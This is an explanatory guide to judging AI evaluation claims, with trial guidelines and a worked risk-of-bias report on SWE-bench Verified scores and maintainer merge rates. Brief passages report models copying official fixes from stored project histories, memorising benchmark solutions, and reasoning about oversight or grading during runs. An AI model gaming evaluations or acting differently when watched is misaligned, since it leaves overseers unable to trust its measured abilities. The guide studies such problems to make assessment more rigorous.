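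### How to run and judge a trial of AI use

An assessor can judge these trials with RoB 2 because they compare groups of people. The trials also face some problems that drug trials rarely do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles. Three are construct, internal and external validity, which mean the same as they do for benchmarks. The fourth is statistical conclusion validity, which means that the data are strong enough to support the stated result. The fifth is that outsiders should be able to check and repeat the work.

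One threat specific to AI is that people in the control group may secretly use a model. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to doing so occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants may also pass on what they learn to people in the other group, so it is better to randomise whole classes, as Li and colleagues did, than individual students. A company may also update its model during the trial, so researchers should keep to one version where they can.

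For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The university trial, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.038, would not meet it. The stricter threshold makes false positives less likely but requires larger trials. To detect a doubling, the laboratory study would need about 540 people per group instead of about 320. For dangerous capabilities, where missing a real effect may be the worse error, an assessor should look at the whole confidence interval, not only at whether the result passes the threshold.

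The guidelines also include a template for stating a result, which names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. It has nearly the same parts as a target claim, so an assessor can compare the two directly. No one has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines produce more reliable results, and the paper acknowledges that some research teams will find the guidelines demanding.

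Cost and delay are the usual reasons for not running trials. According to the essay from METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Two leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to the same essay, though a benchmark can be rerun on each new model. Delay is the more serious problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

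Critics can therefore object that a trial's results are out of date before anyone can use them. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data 16 months before their paper appeared in print, and the success rates they measured are weak evidence of how a model released since then would perform. This is a good reason not to apply a trial's exact figures to a newer system.

Some of a trial's findings stay valid for longer. The control group's results don't depend on the model, so the laboratory trial still provides a baseline for how many novices succeed with only the internet. Users' habits, such as leaving out symptoms, probably change more slowly than models do. Researchers can also give a new model the messages that users wrote in an old trial. This updates part of the result with little effort, but it can't show how those users would have responded to the new replies.

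METR's essay proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. Each trial would then check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. The plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can do for a model on its own servers but not for one people have already downloaded.

If a target claim is about what people achieve and nobody has tested the system with people, an assessor should usually rate the outcome domain as "high concern". The BenchmarkCard question about who makes the final decision is a quick way to spot such a claim. The alternative is to narrow the claim to the quality of the answers.

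For many products, a trial is much easier than these examples suggest. The furniture shop could randomly send half of its customers to the assistant and half to its staff, then count how many in each group have their problem resolved, as the target claim defines it. It should assign customers rather than individual chats, so that someone who writes twice stays in the same group. If the true rates are 90% and 84%, about 490 customers in each group would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also measure the assistant's success rate among the shop's customers to within about three percentage points.

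## Reaching an overall judgement: a completed report on a coding benchmark

After judging every domain, an assessor has seven ratings for bias, four for applicability, and perhaps a deployment estimate or results from a trial with real users. Readers want to know what these mean together for the target claim. The assessor should choose the rules for combining the ratings before rating any domain. Otherwise, they will be tempted to pick rules that give a convenient answer.

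### Rules for combining the ratings

The assessor should not add the ratings up. A total would let readers sort hundreds of results and distinguish a result with one fault from a result with six, but it would depend heavily on the scale used. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Risk of bias assessments*, described quality scoring as "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* applied four established scales to the trials in two cancer reviews. The number of comparisons from "high quality" studies ranged from 2 to 14 for head and neck cancer, depending on the scale, and from 0 to 9 for colon cancer. All four scales had published evidence of reliability and validity, so a reviewer can't use that evidence to choose between them.

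The overall rating for bias should instead be no better than the rating for the worst domain, as in RoB 2, because a flawless grader can't make up for leaked answers. A drawback of this rule is that adding domains makes an instrument harsher. If each domain had an independent 80% chance of being at low risk, 33% of results would be at low risk overall with five domains, but only 21% with seven. The share of "low" results is therefore a poor basis for comparing instruments. The rule also makes it important to keep "high" for problems serious enough to discredit the whole result, as Higgins and colleagues advise.

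An "unclear" domain must never count as low risk, because evaluators could then improve their rating by leaving out bad news. It shouldn't count as high risk either. *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression* criticises a review of electroconvulsive therapy by Read and colleagues for putting trials with no evidence of a safeguard in the same category as trials that clearly lacked it. Readers then can't tell badly run trials from briefly described ones.

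The overall rating is therefore high if any domain is high. If no domain is high but at least one is unclear, the overall rating is unclear. Otherwise, it is the worst of the remaining ratings. Several domains with "some concerns" can also make the overall rating high, as in RoB 2. Many results will be rated unclear, which is frustrating for anyone who needs a decision, but they will at least know what to ask the evaluators.

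For each problem, the assessor should state whether it makes the score too high or too low. RoB 2 makes this optional and advises against guessing. Knowing the direction is more useful for a single pass rate, because a buyer who fears an inflated score can largely ignore errors that lower it. However, readers who see one error in each direction may assume the two cancel out. They cancel only if they are about the same size, which usually nobody has measured, so the assessor should often write "both ways" without giving a net direction.

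Bias and applicability need separate overall ratings because a reader with another deployment in mind can reuse the judgement on bias but not the one on applicability. The distinction may not matter to a buyer, who can use neither a wrong score nor an irrelevant one. Only the verdict on the target claim combines the two ratings. The evidence supports the claim if both ratings are low, and supports it in part if the worse one is "some concerns". It does not support the claim if either is high. If neither is high but at least one is unclear, the verdict is "undecided".

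### The claim and the benchmark

The example claim is that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified resolves 60% of real issues, which are bug reports or requests that people file with software projects. People rarely put the claim so bluntly, but some arguments rely on something close to it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, and calls SWE-bench "the most direct evidence" of what agents can do.

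The short version omits most of what a target claim needs. A fuller one might read:

> A coding agent released in 2025 scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified. In the year after its release, it will resolve 60% of the issues that people give it from open-source projects, working alone with one attempt at each. An issue counts as resolved if the project's maintainers would merge the agent's change. The comparison is with changes written by human contributors.

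Maintainers are the people who decide which changes to merge into a project's official code.

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, using issues that 12 Python projects had already fixed. The model writes a patch for each issue without seeing the automatic tests that check it, and the patch must pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.

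Many of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software developers (93, according to Epoch AI) to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Django supplies 46% of those 500.

A score of 60% would have been excellent in early 2025, when the best models scored 40% to 52%, but it is now low. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports scores from 64.0% to 89.4% for 18 models.

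### OpenAI's case against the benchmark

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

It blamed the benchmark for many of them. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 hard tasks in its audit, and 59.4% of the tasks were faulty. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation". That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that dealt with three.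 The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI also argued that the benchmark was contaminated, because models from three developers could recall official fixes or task details. It reported evidence that models are more likely to solve a task they have seen before, but did not estimate how many points this adds to a score.

The two faults interact. A test that requires an unguessable name will fail a model that has never seen the fix and pass one that has memorised it. If the roughly 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model that hadn't seen the fixes could score above 83.6%. A model that scores 89.4% on all 500 tasks must have passed at least 29 of the faulty ones. Memorisation would explain this, but some of those tasks may be hard rather than impossible, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a name.

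OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. The evidence for this conclusion is strong for gains of a few points near the top of the scale, but weaker for a score of 60%, because a model can reach 60% without passing any of the faulty tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues' stricter SWE-ABS tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.56 points. *More Effort or a Different Model?* recounted the published verdicts for 39 agents and found that the stricter tests rejected 18.6% of passing patches, close to the 19.8% originally reported. At that rate, a score of 60% would fall to about 49%.

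### METR's study of maintainers

Even a perfect set of tests would show only that a patch works. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass tests. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush conducted the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI ran before it changed its set-up.

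The researchers didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. Some may have guessed, since the human patches were already part of the projects and AI code often has a recognisable style. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason, and rated how close it was to being good enough to merge.

For the main result, the researchers counted every AI patch that failed the automatic tests as rejected. To check this assumption, they had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This suggests that unfair tests lowered these agents' scores less than OpenAI's audit might imply. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI counted faulty tasks whether or not an agent had written a good patch for them.

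The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore partly reflects the reviewer's taste or the artificial conditions. To allow for this, METR divided each merge rate by 68%. The automatic tests accept every human patch, so the pass rates needed no adjustment.

Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below pass rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points below them afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. Before the adjustment, merge rates were roughly a third to a half of pass rates. For a model that scores 60%, this gives:

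| Step | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of issues with a patch that maintainers would merge | 60% × 1/3 = 20% | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| The same share relative to human patches | 20% / 68% ≈ 29% | 30% / 68% ≈ 44% |

Subtracting METR's average gaps from 60% gives 25.1% and 35.8%, which fall near the middle of the two ranges.

The unadjusted figures show how many issues would end in a merge if these maintainers judged the patches as submitted. The adjusted figures are better for comparing agents with people, but they rely on just 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. An unadjusted merge rate of 25% could therefore be between 31% and 46% of the human baseline, which is still well below 60%.

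After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the project's strictness can't be distinguished from the reviewer's.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue, faults that the automatic tests had missed. The gap METR found therefore combines grading error with a mismatch between passing tests and being fit to merge.

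METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The researchers think better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without the automatic checks they normally use. However, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

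### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in METR's study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with later models. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than pass rates. *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and found that a flat line predicted them better than METR's rising line. Five models are too few to establish either trend, and a commenter objected that the sample mixes developers' top models with cheaper ones.

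Newer models still write patches that pass the tests but violate a project's policies. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* turned the written policies of the 12 SWE-bench Verified projects into 823 automatic checks. For example, Django requires a particular command for testing whether a value is true, but one agent's passing patch used a different one. When four models from 2026 had to find the policies themselves, they passed the functional tests on 74.6% to 94.4% of tasks but violated 43.1% of the policies that applied.

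A maintainer would not necessarily reject a change for these violations. They might fix a badly worded commit message in seconds, and human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of a sample of the checks as valid. Some of the violations are also easy to prevent. When told to look for the policies, agents did so in only 28.9% of runs, and giving them the policies in a file raised compliance by about 9 points.

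*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write its 150 tasks and the grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch gets zero if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise earns a weighted score. The percentages are therefore not merge rates. The developers report each model's score at its best-scoring reasoning level, which slightly favours models with more levels to choose from. Cognition, which developed the benchmark, sells a coding agent.

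An agent with a low merge rate may still be useful to a programmer who can correct its work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models seem to speed developers up considerably, whereas early 2025 models slowed experienced ones down. The size of the speed-up is uncertain because some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work.

### The completed report

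The table shows an assessment of a 60% score from the set-up Epoch AI used before February 2026, with one attempt per task. The third column gives the likely error if someone interprets the score according to the target claim.

| Domain | Rating | Error in the 60% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item selection | Low risk | Little | The tasks have a stated source, and reviewers dropped tasks for unclear descriptions or unfair tests, not because of models' scores. |
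| Contamination | High risk | Too high | The tasks and fixes are public. Models from all three developers that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them. |
| Elicitation | Some concerns | Too low | Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI improved its set-up. |
| Grading | High risk | Both ways | Stricter tests reject about a fifth of passing patches, but at least 16% of tasks have faults that can fail good ones. |
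| Missing runs | Low risk | Little | Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks. Including them would give a score between 58.1% and 61.3%. |
| Selective reporting | Low risk | Little | Epoch AI runs models through a standard set-up and publishes its changes. A developer's own score would often be unclear. |
| Evaluation awareness | Unclear | Unknown | GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight or grading in 29% of SWE-bench runs. Nobody has measured the effect on its score. |
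| **Overall bias** | **High risk** | **Both ways** | **Contamination and grading** |
| Tasks | High concern | Probably too high | All the tasks are in Python and nearly half are from Django. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. |
| Users | Some concerns | Too high | Real users wrote the issues, but reviewers removed unclear ones. |
| System and environment | Some concerns | Probably too low | The agent worked without network access, in a simpler set-up than many commercial products. |
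| Outcome | High concern | Too high | Maintainers would merge patches for only a third to a half as many issues as the pass rate suggests. |
| **Overall applicability** | **High concern** | **Too high** | **Tasks and outcome** |

The verdict is that the score does not support the claim. Several errors point in opposite directions, but METR's study measured the outcome in the claim directly, and the result was far below 60%. A claim that the evidence does support is:

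> If a coding agent from mid-2024 to late 2025 scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest would merge its first-attempt patch for roughly 20% to 30% of the benchmark's issues from those projects. This is about 29% to 44% of the rate at which they accept human patches already merged into their projects.

The corrected claim still covers only the benchmark's old issues. The merge rate on new issues could be lower, because the maintainers would probably have accepted any official fix that an agent remembered. Feedback from a reviewer could raise it. For an agent released in late 2026, the assessor should treat the rate as unknown.

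### If the claim is only that one model beats another

A benchmark can be less accurate and still support a comparison between two models, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change which one scores higher. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 40% in the same set-up. If the claim is that A resolves more real issues than B, four of the report's ratings change.

| Domain | Rating for the original claim | Rating for "A beats B" | Reason for the change |
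|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | High risk | Unclear | Equal exposure would probably preserve the order, but nobody has compared how much each model has seen. |
| Grading | High risk | Some concerns | The grading errors would have to differ greatly between the models to reverse a 20-point lead. |
| Tasks | High concern | Some concerns | A model that is much better at short Python fixes is probably better at other fixes too. |
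| Outcome | High concern | Some concerns | A large lead in passing patches makes a lead in acceptable ones likely, but models differ in code quality. |

The bias rating is now "unclear" and the applicability rating is "some concerns", so the verdict changes from "not supported" to "undecided". The evaluators could make progress by running both models on issues filed after both models' training cutoffs. If A kept a clear lead and evaluation awareness made little difference, the evidence would partly support the claim.

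If A leads by only two points, the grading risk stays high and the evidence does not support the claim. In the SWE-ABS results, the top agent on the original tests led the second-place agent by 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, but trailed it by 3.2 points on the stricter tests.

METR's results show why the outcome rating is not low. METR estimated the length of task that each of five models could complete half of the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. GPT-5 ranked second, at 39 minutes, based on the automatic tests, but tied for last with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at two minutes, based on the maintainers' decisions. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks take people a similar length of time. But it also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which is consistent with GPT-5's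 drop in rank.

The choice of benchmark can also affect how far apart models appear. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, leading models that looked close on public leaderboards were much further apart on a benchmark of longer tasks, where GPT-5.5 led by 16 points.

### Objections to structured reports

Critics can object that these reports take too long. SWE-bench Verified had been widely used for 18 months when OpenAI published its case against it, and engineers did more than 800 separate reviews for OpenAI's audit alone. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long.

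Much of the completed report can be reused for another model, though. The ratings for item selection, tasks and users would be the same for any model, so the assessor would mainly have to update the other domains, such as contamination and elicitation.

AI agents can also do some of the checking. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 of its 731 tasks. Agents investigated these and, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the same tasks, and the engineers' reviews judged 249 broken. The agents were useful but missed problems, especially tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A team in a hurry could use agents for the first pass and have its engineers focus on the domains most likely to change the verdict.

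A developer that knows the signalling questions can also game a structured report by writing its documentation to earn a "yes" for each one. For example, it might truthfully say it blocked internet access, even though the agent could find the official fix in the project's stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from such histories. An assessor should therefore ask for logs wherever a "yes" would change the rating, and answer "no information" if the developer refuses.

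Assessors can cheat too. The critics of the electroconvulsive therapy review argue that its scale was biased towards poor ratings. Fixing the questions and the target claim in advance makes cheating harder, as does having two people rate each domain separately. Neither precaution helps much if both assessors work for a competitor, so the report should name the assessors and their employers.

The objection about false authority is the hardest to answer. A table of ratings looks like a measurement, but trained assessors often disagree, and the working set is unvalidated. Careful experts also make mistakes. OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination before recommending it, but withdrew the recommendation within five months, according to the dates in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's two reviews put the share of broken tasks at 27% and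 34%, while a separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

Assessors can reduce the danger by dating the report, publishing their disagreements and giving a reason for every rating, so that readers can change ratings they think are wrong. For example, someone who doubts that contamination matters much at 60% can change that rating to "some concerns". The overall risk of bias would still be high because of the rating for grading. Even a reader who rejected both ratings would have to explain why METR's merge rates don't undermine the original claim before accepting it.
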